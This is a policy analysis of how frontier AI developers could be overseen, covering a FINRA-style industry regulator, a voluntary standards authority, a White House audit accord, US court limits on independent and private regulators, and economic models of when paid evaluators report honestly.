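A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is an industry body with legal power over its members, supervised by a federal agency. In April, Thomas (2026) proposed one for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, published on the legal website Lawfare.

The argument is that a developer who tests for longer releases its models later, and may lose customers and investors to a rival that tests less. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new releases because it didn't want to be bound while competitors were "blazing ahead". Thomas also says that OpenAI had cut its testing time. If every frontier developer has to join the same body and follow the same rules, being careful doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. A statute would also protect them from antitrust law, under which rivals could get into trouble for agreeing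 among themselves to delay their products.

FINRA shows how such a body can work. A firm has to join to trade securities for customers. FINRA raises its $1.3 billion budget from the industry, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. Members can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then to a federal court. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas would like to update AI tests in the same way. A later section examines how well FINRA has protected investors.

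The idea soon spread to AI companies and the federal government. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance, and Google's adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO". In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. He told Axios that it should be running before the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for an independent regulator that would be modelled on FINRA and report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was then reviewing the plan.

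Every proposal up to this point included federal supervision, but most included little detail on enforcement. Thomas, who lists them in the July article, notes a rough consensus that models should meet standards before release, but finds nothing in the proposals about who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that disputed or ignored a result.

### How a supervised body could work

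Thomas's July design is meant to fill that gap. The body's own enforcement staff would examine developers, from the selection of training data to the monitoring of models after release, and different staff would design the tests. Every model, including those that only the developer's employees use, would have to pass a set of safety evaluations before deployment. One advantage over the July FRONTIER text is that the body would assign its own examiners, so a developer could not choose a lenient one.

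If examiners suspected a violation and the developer disagreed, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. In the rare cases where they could not, there would be a formal hearing, and the developer could then appeal to the board, the supervising agency and a federal court. The body would impose lighter measures, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender, while the agency would handle large fines and the suspension of models already on the market. The April version allowed the body itself to suspend a model, so the later design relies more on the government for serious penalties.

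Developers would no longer fund the body directly either. In April Thomas proposed that AI companies pay fees, but by July the plan was a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. A law would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy, so that nobody could underfund the body, and no single developer could threaten to stop paying. The levy would not fully separate the body from developers, because Google both develops frontier models and sells computing power, but it is much better than a fee from the company being evaluated.

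The board is harder to design. Thomas first wanted a seat for every member company plus some independent directors, and later switched to elected industry seats, with independent directors outnumbering them by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Under Thomas's plan, a new independent director would need a majority of both groups. Thomas wants directors whom the industry respects, but this rule would also let the industry members block anyone they expected to be strict. The supervising agency could veto a weak nominee, but it could not use the veto to seat a strong one whom the industry had rejected.

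Thomas expects members to favour enforcement because each wants its rivals examined. That seems right when a rule costs some companies much more than others. The argument is weaker for a test that would delay everybody. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, and a dozen companies can agree fairly easily that a test is unreasonable. Thomas accepts that a small membership concentrates power, and wants strong whistleblower protection and a supervisor willing to step in. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could write one.

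That supervisor would need technical skill. The SEC has long overseen industry bodies, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge a model's hacking or biological abilities. The July article instead proposes making CAISI's testing arm the supervisor and keeping it in the Commerce Department. Even with an industry body, then, the government would still have to pay for a competent testing office, though it could be smaller than one that did all the testing.

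Thomas also sees the body as protection from the White House. A president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency that supervises AI will follow the politics of the administration. A private board whose members only the board can dismiss is harder to pressure. But the supervising agency would approve the body's budget and rules, so a president who controlled the agency would still have considerable influence over the body. The courts have also limited how much public power Congress may give private organisations, a subject for the next section.

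Thomas also objects to the licensed evaluators in the "regulatory markets" proposal. Thomas argues that the government would have to develop and run its own tests to know whether an auditor's results are right, duplicating the auditor's work. An industry body could do the audits itself and avoid the second layer of testing.

Thomas's objection overlooks what the second layer is for. If the industry body did the audits, the government would find it just as hard to know whether the results were right, and would have to repeat some of the audits to find out. Repeating a sample also costs far less than repeating everything. The objection does apply to a licensor that plans no re-testing, which the FRONTIER text would allow.

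### The version without a supervisor

The federal plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to a 24 September report in The Information cited by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The three companies then planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively named the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

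The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, which is the nearest private equivalent of federal licensing. But the companies under audit would jointly run the body that decides who may audit them. If an auditor published a damning report on one of the founding companies, an Under Secretary of Commerce might come under pressure to withdraw the auditor's federal licence, but would not be working for that company.

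The companies had not set out the authority's enforcement powers when these reports appeared. Without a statute, it can't compel anyone to join, and it could penalize members only under a contract they had chosen to sign. A developer that expected to fail could stay out, which brings back the competitive problem that Thomas wanted an SRO to solve. Members would also lack the antitrust exemption that Congress could give them. As a stopgap, Thomas suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would shield the companies from antitrust liability. That would require the administration's support, and the federal version was stopped because it lacked that support.

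An authority of this kind could still help with accuracy. The developers know more than anyone else about how their models fail, and common tests would make their results easier to compare. Acceptance looks much harder. Even people who aren't generally hostile to technology companies have criticised self-regulation. Stan mentions that Bill Gates called it insufficient for AI in the same month, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it too.

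As of December 2026, the companies' target date has not passed. The supervised version has no obvious route through Congress, because the three main bills rely on licensed firms or government staff rather than an industry body.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The accord contained four commitments but no dates, which came from a meeting in early December with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan lists the dates, citing a White House statement.

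By 31 December each company should hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

A company could thus hire its auditor a month before it finishes the standards the auditor will apply. Those standards are the company's own internal ones and, as in FRONTIER's yearly audit, the auditor would not have to judge whether they were any good. The accord sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing the audit, so a company could comply in December by signing a contract.

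The accord requires an "external" auditor but doesn't define independence. A consultancy that had helped a developer write its safety policies would count as external, as would a firm that got most of its income from that developer. FRONTIER would at least restrict financial ties between a developer and its yearly auditor. The chief executive of the audit firm Schellman has criticised the accord. Schellman sells such audits, so it stands to gain if the rules increase demand for them.

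Even a company that tries may have difficulty finding an auditor everybody trusts. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some outside evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about dangers from AI. A developer that hires one of these evaluators may be accused of ideology, and one that hires a commercial firm may be accused of buying a clean report. These accusations affect who believes the audit, even though they don't show whether it was accurate.

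The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises companies for still selecting their own outside assessors and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. This would change the accord's approach to paying and qualifying evaluators without creating a federal licence, although developers could still refuse access to accredited evaluators.

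The accord leaves access up to the developer, and even generous access may not be enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines companies' promises to let outside evaluators see their operations, and how to make sure the results are useful. Without an agreed question to answer, an auditor who can read every log may still produce a long report that settles very little.

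The accord carries no penalties. A company that missed a deadline would not break the law, but it would annoy the White House, which is not a trivial risk after the Fable 5 episode. Two weeks before the accord, ARI and its allies told Senate leaders that companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted audits to be both mandatory and independent.

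Coverage is also uneven. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISSI but isn't among the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but aren't among the five developers with listed CAISSI agreements. Developers can choose the form of scrutiny that suits them, or choose neither.

The accord's advantage over the other proposals is speed. Its auditors could begin work in January, while neither FRONTIER nor SAFE could require a report from an evaluator for about a year at the earliest. Whether the accord's auditors report anything in that time will depend on the deadlines in their contracts, which the developers will write.

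## What US courts allow

An evaluator can come under pressure from the companies it examines or from the president. Congress is fairly free to protect evaluators from the companies, but the Supreme Court has limited how far Congress can protect them from the president. One line of cases governs who can fire the federal official who licenses evaluators. Another governs how much government power Congress may give a private body, which matters most for an industry regulator modelled on FINRA.

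### Who can fire the licensor

For most of the past century, Congress's standard way of protecting a regulator from the White House was to put several commissioners in charge, give them fixed terms, and let the president dismiss them only "for cause", such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court approved this in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), after President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two years into a seven-year term. The Court had ruled in 1926 that presidents may fire executive officials at will, but it made an exception for the FTC because it thought the commission's work was more like a legislature's or a court's.

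Later rulings narrowed the exception. *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. The board is probably the closest existing counterpart to the licensor in the AI bills. The SEC could remove the board's members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court struck down the board members' protection but left the board in operation. In *Seila Law* (2020), it also struck down protection against removal for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

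The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) then overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court ruled six to three on 29 June that he could fire them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies. The majority held that officials who do these things use the president's power, so the president must be able to fire them at will.

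Under the decision, Congress can still create independent bodies that use no executive power, such as one that only investigates and informs Congress. The majority also excluded the Federal Reserve and special courts, such as the Tax Court, from its ruling. Accounts differ on *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads it as upholding the job protection of Federal Reserve governors, while *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not let a governor argue her case. On either reading, a new AI licensor could not claim the Federal Reserve's exception, because that exception rests on a tradition that goes back to the first national banks.

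### An Under Secretary, a commission or a private board

Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses evaluators. That would probably make the Under Secretary an "inferior officer", an official who works under a superior such as a department head. Whoever appoints an inferior officer can normally dismiss them, so the Secretary could fire the Under Secretary, and the president could fire a Secretary who refused. *Slaughter* didn't settle whether the president could fire the Under Secretary directly, but this would affect only how quickly and publicly the dismissal happened.

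Congress could try to let the Secretary dismiss the Under Secretary only for cause. The Court has allowed such rules for some inferior officers, but its recent cases describe that exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority. An official who writes the licensing rules for a whole industry doesn't fit that description well. Requiring Senate confirmation would be legally safer, but it would give the Senate a say only in who gets the job.

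Before June, a bipartisan commission with fixed terms would have been the obvious answer, but now the president could probably fire its members too. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still use voting rules. If a five-member commission with three members from the president's party needed four votes to revoke an evaluator's licence, a president who fired the other two would leave it unable to revoke any licence until the Senate confirmed another member.

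A rule like that could protect an evaluator that had just published an embarrassing report. It would also protect a careless evaluator that deserved to lose its licence, since a president could paralyse the commission by firing its members. Congress would have to choose which decisions need the extra vote, and it could set different rules for granting and revoking a licence.

Congress should also plan for a court striking down the licensor's job protection. In *Slaughter*, the majority noted that it usually removes an invalid job protection and leaves the rest of the law intact. If Congress gave a licensor broad powers on the assumption that it would be independent, a court could therefore leave those powers in place and give the president control of them. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much power had it known this would happen.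 He also warned that a president could combine several agencies' powers against an out-of-favour business. Congress could at least specify in an AI law which powers lapse if the job protection is struck down.

A licensed private evaluator has more legal protection than the official who licenses it. The president can fire the official without giving a reason, but the official needs a legal reason to revoke the evaluator's licence. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act, normally requires the agency to give the evaluator written notice and a chance to correct the problem first. The evaluator could then challenge a revocation in court. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to impose such general procedural rules. These rules protect evaluators only partially, because a firm might close before it won its case, and an evaluator that fears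 losing its licence may soften a report even if nobody threatens it.

Civil-service law usually protects government evaluators below the top level from dismissal. But it exempts policymaking jobs, and Gorsuch noted that presidents can classify more and more jobs that way. A later section covers reports that the White House directed staff at the Commerce Department's testing office.

The president's removal power does not reach the board of a private body, which is part of Thomas's case for an industry body. Thomas would also give board members staggered terms of more than four years. The board would be beyond the president's removal power only if the courts agreed that the body was private. They have treated Amtrak, the national passenger railway, as part of the government because Congress created it for public purposes and the government controls its board. Under Thomas's plan, the supervising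 agency could veto new board members but would not choose them, so the body would probably count as private. Giving the agency more control over the board would make that less certain.

### How much power a private body can hold

Private bodies face a different limit, the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars the government from giving a private party governmental power without supervising how it is used. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces this rule to two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the largest producers negotiate wages and hours that bound their smaller competitors. Four years later, it accepted a scheme in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change the proposals.

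*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how light the supervision can be. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecom companies pay into a fund that helps make service affordable across the country. A private non-profit prepares the estimates that the FCC uses to set the payments. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped these estimates. The Court held that the arrangement was lawful as long as the estimates couldn't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

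Punishing a company raises a harder problem than recommending a number. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA wanted to expel a brokerage firm through a fast-track procedure. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because it would force the firm to close its securities business, and a later SEC ruling couldn't undo that, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. The court did not forbid FINRA to investigate or fine its members.

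Appeals courts disagree about how much enforcement a private body can do, and the leading dispute is about horse racing. Congress created a private authority to police doping and racetrack safety under FTC oversight. The authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found these enforcement powers unconstitutional because the FTC can't stop an investigation or a charge and only reviews penalties afterwards. By then the accused may already have settled. The Sixth Circuit upheld the same law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, reasoning that the FTC can review penalties and could write rules to restrain the authority. The losing parties in both cases had asked the Supreme Court to review the rulings, and their petitions were still pending in early September 2026.

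### What this means for AI evaluators

Courts would probably allow a licensed evaluator that only reports. Under the July FRONTIER text, the evaluator's recommendations wouldn't bind the developer, and only the Commerce Secretary could halt a model. The evaluator would have a right to see records, but the government would impose the fine if a developer refused. A court could object if the evaluator itself could seize evidence or impose the fine.

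The risk is greater if a model can't go on sale without an evaluator's approval. A private firm could keep a competitor's model off the market for months, or keep a start-up from selling its model until it ran out of money. Expulsion would have destroyed Alpine's brokerage business, but a delay might not destroy a large company, so *Alpine* doesn't settle the question. Congress could largely avoid the risk by having the evaluator make a recommendation and a federal official decide, with a quick appeal. Schiff's MONITOR Act would be safest in that form.

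Under *Consumers' Research*, though, the official could approve every recommendation without reading it carefully. Requiring the official's approval might therefore satisfy a court without making any verdict more accurate. If Congress wants someone to repeat a sample of the tests, it will have to require that separately.

An industry body that writes binding rules needs closer supervision. Thomas originally proposed that the body update AI tests the way FINRA makes minor rule changes, with federal review only afterwards. By July, Thomas had concluded that the supervising agency must approve every new rule, and that some courts would also want the agency to have the power to edit the rules. This makes the body slower than it would have been under the original proposal, although an agency with enough technical staff could approve routine changes quickly.

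*Carter Coal* also matters because an AI industry body might have only a dozen members. Thomas would make foreign developers follow the body's rules without giving them a vote. They could complain, as the small coal producers did, that their competitors were regulating them. Thomas replies that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they didn't write. Real federal review of the rules would be a stronger answer, because the companies could then take their objections to somebody other than a competitor.

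Thomas's plan looks most vulnerable on enforcement. The agency could enforce the rules alongside the industry body, but the Fifth Circuit wanted an agency that could stop the private body's investigations. SpaceX, which owns xAI and has its headquarters in Texas, could challenge the plan in that circuit. Congress could meet the objection by letting the agency halt any investigation, but a president could then tell the agency to halt an investigation of a friendly company.

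### Two objections to a FINRA for AI

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets, thinks better supervision wouldn't be enough. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its staff examine firms, enforce federal law and write regulations without being appointed as the Constitution requires for federal officers. The president must nominate officers and the Senate must confirm them, although Congress may let the president, a court or a department head appoint inferior officers. On this view, an AI regulator modeled on FINRA would be unlawful from the start.

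FINRA argues that its staff are not federal officers. Its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), filed in the Alpine case, describes it as a private corporation that continues a centuries-old tradition of self-regulation in securities. The D.C. Circuit did not decide the appointments question, which Morgan treats as settled. Thomas can also point out that Congress has used supervised industry bodies for futures trading and the electricity grid. But AI has no comparable tradition of self-regulation, so a court could reject this argument from a new AI body even if it accepted FINRA's on historical grounds.

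The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects on more practical grounds that supervision can cure the constitutional problem but brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that people wanted an industry body to avoid. This happened in securities regulation. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the exchanges to lead, with the government holding its power in reserve. After self-regulation fell short, Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and FINRA now works under much closer control.

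Thomas would slow that drift by limiting the subjects on which the agency may edit rules. The agency would have to give reasons, and the private body could challenge the agency in court. Thomas also notes that the SEC rarely uses its power to edit. This answer is reasonable for rulemaking, where the private body would still do most of the drafting, but less convincing for serious penalties, for which Thomas already relies on the agency.

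Cato would instead divide the work among several private evaluation bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject. One for hacking might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. These bodies could test and audit, but a federal agency would make any decision to block a release or punish a company, or at least review it before it took effect. This arrangement is close to licensing private evaluators, and it would be easier to defend in court than a single body with all of these powers. But it might leave nobody responsible for a danger that falls between two agencies.

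Another way to avoid the delegation cases is to rely on industry self-regulation instead of a statute. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article from George Washington University Law School, predicts that much of the near-term regulation of AI will come from industry itself and identifies antitrust law as the main constraint. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan would fit this model and would hold no government power for a court to take away.

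### What Congress can promise

None of these rulings prevents Congress from making evaluators more independent of developers. Congress could stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, pay for evaluations from a common fund, or make staff wait before moving between evaluators and developers. It could also ask the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to re-inspect a sample of cases. The president can't fire that office's head, but the office would have to leave any punishment to an official the president can fire.

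| Arrangement | What the law can promise about the president | What it can promise about developers |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed evaluator that only reports | The president can't fire its staff, and the licensor needs a legal reason to revoke its licence | Strict rules on payment, selection and conflicts of interest, if Congress writes them |
| Licensed evaluator whose approval a release requires | The same protection for the evaluator, but a federal official should make the final decision | The same rules, with more money at stake |
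| Government evaluator | Some job protection for ordinary staff, probably none for the agency's leaders | Public salaries and federal ethics rules |
| Bipartisan commission | Probably no job protection for members, but voting rules can block one-party decisions | Public salaries and federal ethics rules |
| Supervised industry body | The president can't fire its board, but controls the agency that approves its rules | A majority of independent directors, and federal review |
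| Voluntary industry body | No formal presidential control | Only what the companies agree to, within antitrust law |
| Inspection office that reports to Congress | Protected terms, as long as it only investigates and reports | Public funding and a free choice of cases to inspect |

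## What economic theory predicts about an evaluator's honesty

Congress can write strict rules on who chooses and pays an evaluator. How much those rules would improve its reports depends on what the evaluator could gain or lose by reporting unfavorable findings.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an evaluator has found a serious problem in a client's model and is deciding whether to report it. Let R be the profit it expects from the client's future business, and q the chance that an honest report would cost it that business. If it hides the problem, there is a chance p that the licensor will find out and punish it by revoking a licence worth L and imposing a fine F. Hiding the problem saves the evaluator qR on average and costs it p(L + F) on average. An evaluator that cares only about money will be honest when

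p(L + F) ≥ qR

Suppose a client's business is worth $20 million to an evaluator, an honest report has a 50% chance of losing it, and being punished for a cover-up would cost the evaluator $60 million in fines and the loss of its licence. An honest report then costs the evaluator $10 million on average, so the chance of punishment must be at least 10/60, or about 17%, for honesty to be as profitable as hiding the problem. If the licensor punished only one cover-up in ten, the evaluator would expect to lose $6 million by hiding the problem, $4 million less than by reporting it.

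The licensor has to discover the cover-up and be willing to act on it. If it revoked the licence in only half of the cases it discovered, it would have to discover about a third of all cover-ups for 17% of them to end in revocation.

Many evaluators would report a dangerous model whatever the consequences for them. We can't use the condition to estimate how many, but we can use it to identify rules that put honest evaluators at a disadvantage. Such rules matter even if nobody lies, because a strict firm that keeps losing clients will shrink while lenient competitors grow.

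### Few clients and rare disasters

A licence is worth the profit from all the clients it lets the evaluator serve. With n equally valuable clients and no fine, L is nR, and the condition becomes p ≥ q/n. If q is 50%, a 0.5% chance of punishment is enough to keep an evaluator with a hundred clients honest. The required chance rises to 17% with three clients, as in the example above, and to 50% with one.

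Frontier AI is close to the case where an evaluator has only one client. Under the July FRONTIER text, evaluators face almost no penalty besides losing their licence. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers, so if five licensed evaluators competed for them, each might have a single client. Licensing more evaluators might therefore make each of them more dependent on its client.

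The licensor can't rely on disasters to expose bad reports either. If a hidden problem has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that investigators trace back to the report, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to outweigh a $10 million gain. A firm whose main asset is a $60 million licence could not pay that.

Back-checks can raise p before anything goes wrong. If a re-inspection uncovers a hidden problem two times in three, redoing a quarter of the reports gives the necessary 17%. With five developers and two reports a year for each, the licensor would have to redo two or three reports a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit of moderate depth costs $1 million or more, so this would cost a few million dollars a year. The small number of developers therefore makes evaluators cheap to check, even though it also makes them dependent. An evaluator that hides a lasting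 problem also has to hide it again six months later, which gives the licensor another chance to find it. But the inspectors have to be good, because if they rerun the evaluator's own weak test, they will get the same wrong answer.

### Changing who picks and who pays

The table applies the honesty condition, without fines, to several arrangements. The figures are invented, so the comparison between rows matters more than any one number.

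| Arrangement | Assumptions | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer picks and pays; evaluator has three clients | 50% chance of losing $20 million; licence worth $60 million | 17% |
| Developer picks and pays; evaluator has one client | 50% chance of losing $20 million; licence worth $20 million | 50% |
| Common fund pays; developer picks; evaluator has three clients | Same as the first row | 17% |
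| Licensor assigns the evaluator, which has three clients | 10% chance of losing $20 million; licence worth $60 million | 3% |
| Government employee | 10% chance of losing $1 million in extra pay from a later industry job; career worth $2 million | 5% |

Pooling fees removes the reward for leniency only if someone other than the developer also chooses the evaluator. Otherwise, the money still goes to whichever evaluator the developer picks. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they test. A common fund would at least stop a developer from withholding payment or bargaining over the fee, even if the developer still picked the evaluator.

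Assignment lowers q, though probably not to zero. A developer could still offer consulting work to a friendly evaluator, or hire its staff. Government employees can also hope for industry jobs, and may have more to gain from one if their public salary is low. The next section describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested several of these changes together.

Political pressure needs a separate term. Let s be the chance that an honest report costs the evaluator its licence because an official dislikes the finding. The condition becomes

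p(L + F) ≥ qR + sL

With no fine, this adds s to the chance of punishment needed to keep an evaluator honest. If s is 10%, that chance rises from 17% to 27% in the first row of the table, from 3% to 13% for the assigned evaluator, and from 5% to 15% for a government employee, for whom L is the value of the career.

Pressure can also make a valuable licence discourage honesty. Without a fine, the condition for honesty can be rearranged as (p − s)L ≥ qR. If the licensor is more likely to punish an unwelcome truth than a cover-up, s is larger than p, and a more valuable licence makes honesty harder. Legal protections against arbitrary revocation therefore matter for accuracy as well as fairness. An official might also want a damning report on a company that had annoyed the White House, and the evaluator would then have to weigh the risk of being punished for reporting good news in the same way.

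### Shopping among honest evaluators

A developer can get a misleading verdict even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator mistakenly passes an unsafe model 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can try three evaluators and publish only the best result will get a pass for an unsafe model 49% of the time. If each evaluator mistakenly passes 40% of unsafe models, that figure rises to 78%.

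Skreta and Veldkamp studied this problem in a 2009 model of credit ratings. They assumed that rating agencies report truthfully, and showed that noisier ratings give the seller of an investment more opportunity to shop for a favorable one. This is a concern for AI, where reliable tests are hard to build. Evaluators that all use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from shopping but also makes a second opinion less useful.

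*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) also models credit rating agencies that can lie. An agency receives an imperfect signal about an investment and proposes a rating, and the seller pays only if it decides to publish the rating. If the investment fails and buyers discover that the agency lied, they ignore its later ratings. The agency tells the truth when its fee is less than what it expects to lose if it is caught. This is the same honesty condition, with the agency's reputation in place of a licence. Larger and repeat clients are more likely to get inflated ratings.

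Some buyers in the model understand the conflict of interest, while others take every rating at face value. An agency can earn more by inflating its ratings when more buyers are trusting. A federal licence could likewise make inflated evaluations more profitable if it led people to trust evaluators without making cover-ups riskier. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, similarly argues that firms paid by companies to check their compliance benefit from raising expectations of their work while going easy on clients.

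The most surprising result is that two honest agencies can serve the market worse than one honest agency, because the seller has two chances to get a rating that fools the trusting buyers. This is relevant to licensing because Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* leaves open whether there should be one licensed evaluator or a competitive market. But the result doesn't always favor a monopoly. In the model, two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings, and shopping for ratings does harm only when enough buyers are trusting.

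Requiring the seller to buy ratings from both agencies works better than letting it choose. The AI equivalent would be to make developers hire several evaluators and publish every verdict. If all three evaluators in the earlier example had to pass a model, an unsafe one would get through less than 1% of the time, compared with 49% when the developer needs only one pass.

Bolton and colleagues recommend that the seller pay before it sees the rating, that agencies automatically disclose every rating, and that somebody oversee their methods. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the main agencies to accept payment in advance. Advance payment removes the reward for inflating a rating, but it doesn't stop the seller from burying a bad one, so disclosure is necessary too. An agency that has already collected its fee also has less reason to work hard, and if nobody can check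 its accuracy, it will do as little as possible. An assigned evaluator with a guaranteed income, or a civil servant on a fixed salary, could have the same problem.

The July FRONTIER text ensures disclosure to the government by requiring that each report go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It doesn't stop a developer from sounding out several evaluators before hiring one. Bolton and colleagues warn that disclosure rules may miss such informal talks, and suggest that a regulator may need to audit for them.

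### Regulatory markets

Supporters of licensed evaluators have an answer to the shopping problem. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes private regulators that would compete for clients, as FRONTIER's evaluators would. Governments could also authorise these regulators to fine their clients and impose requirements on them, whereas FRONTIER's evaluators can only recommend changes.

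*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) says that private regulators would not compete on how well they achieve public goals. To get and keep a licence, each would have to show that its methods achieve the outcomes the government has set. Competition could then reward cheaper or more convenient methods without rewarding leniency.

This works if the government can measure the outcomes. It could count road accidents, for instance, and revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients had too many. Catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a good regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and a bad one lets it rise to 2%. Even under the bad one, there is about a two-in-three chance of no catastrophe in twenty years. So the government would have to judge the regulators by their tests and working methods, and would need much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

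Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark, proposes letting developers opt in to private oversight in return for protection from lawsuits. That protection could make a favourable verdict worth far more than the fee, giving developers more reason to shop for a lenient evaluator. In *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, Fathom expects market forces to reward companies that follow the best practices instead. This could happen if customers can tell a strict certificate from a lenient one. Otherwise, they will treat both as proof of safety, and the lenient one will usually be easier to get.

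*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) tests the idea with evolutionary game theory, which models people copying whatever strategy seems to work. In its simulations, private regulators choose whether to spend money on good detection tools. AI companies see that choice, then decide whether to develop their systems safely or skip precautions to get ahead. The government can't directly tell good regulators from bad ones, so it has to pay them based on outcomes.

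In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails. Once regulators buy good tools, companies start to act safely and there are no bounties left to earn, so regulators stop spending on detection and companies become unsafe again. It works better to pay regulators by default and take the money back if they miss an unsafe company, as long as the payment at least covers the extra cost of being a good regulator. A detection rate of around 60% gave the best balance, since a much lower rate deterred too few companies and a much higher one slowed down companies whose risks were worth taking.

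FRONTIER's rule on revoking licences resembles the payment scheme that worked, because it punishes an evaluator for missing a problem but not for reporting one that the developer then fails to fix. But the developer pays the evaluator, rather than the government, and Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to regulators that they think will judge them favourably.

The model's payoffs also assume that the government discovers every unsafe company a regulator misses, which would make p 100% in the honesty condition. The model therefore shows how to pay regulators if somebody reliably checks their work, but not how the government would check it. The paper states that the scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently.

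The main simulation has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. In the journal version, Bova et al. (2024) report that cutting the number of regulators to about 10 made no difference, but cutting the AI companies to about 10 weakened the benefits. Frontier AI has fewer developers than that.

The 2023 paper also compares the private market with a government regulator that has the same detection rate. The government regulator prevents more dangerous behaviour because it never stops investing in detection. It does worse overall because it also slows companies down when the risks are low, whereas private regulators stop investing then. A real agency might not be so rigid. More importantly, Bova and colleagues find that overregulation is no longer a serious concern when the harm to outsiders is large enough. Their main argument for the private market over a government regulator is therefore much weaker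 for catastrophic risks.

### Insurance instead of hired evaluators

The legal research group LawAI thinks developers should not choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Its *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance, under which insurers could lose their own capital if they misjudged the risk.

Suppose an insurer sells a developer a policy that pays up to $5 billion after a disaster. If the insurer thinks the chance of a disaster is 0.1% a year, it expects to pay out $5 million a year. If the chance is really 1%, the expected payout is $50 million, so the mistake costs the insurer an average of $45 million a year. A licensed evaluator that missed the same danger, and would lose a $60 million licence only if the disaster happened, would face an expected loss of $600,000 a year. The insurer therefore has much more reason to find out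 the true risk, and its incentive doesn't depend on a licensor catching it lying.

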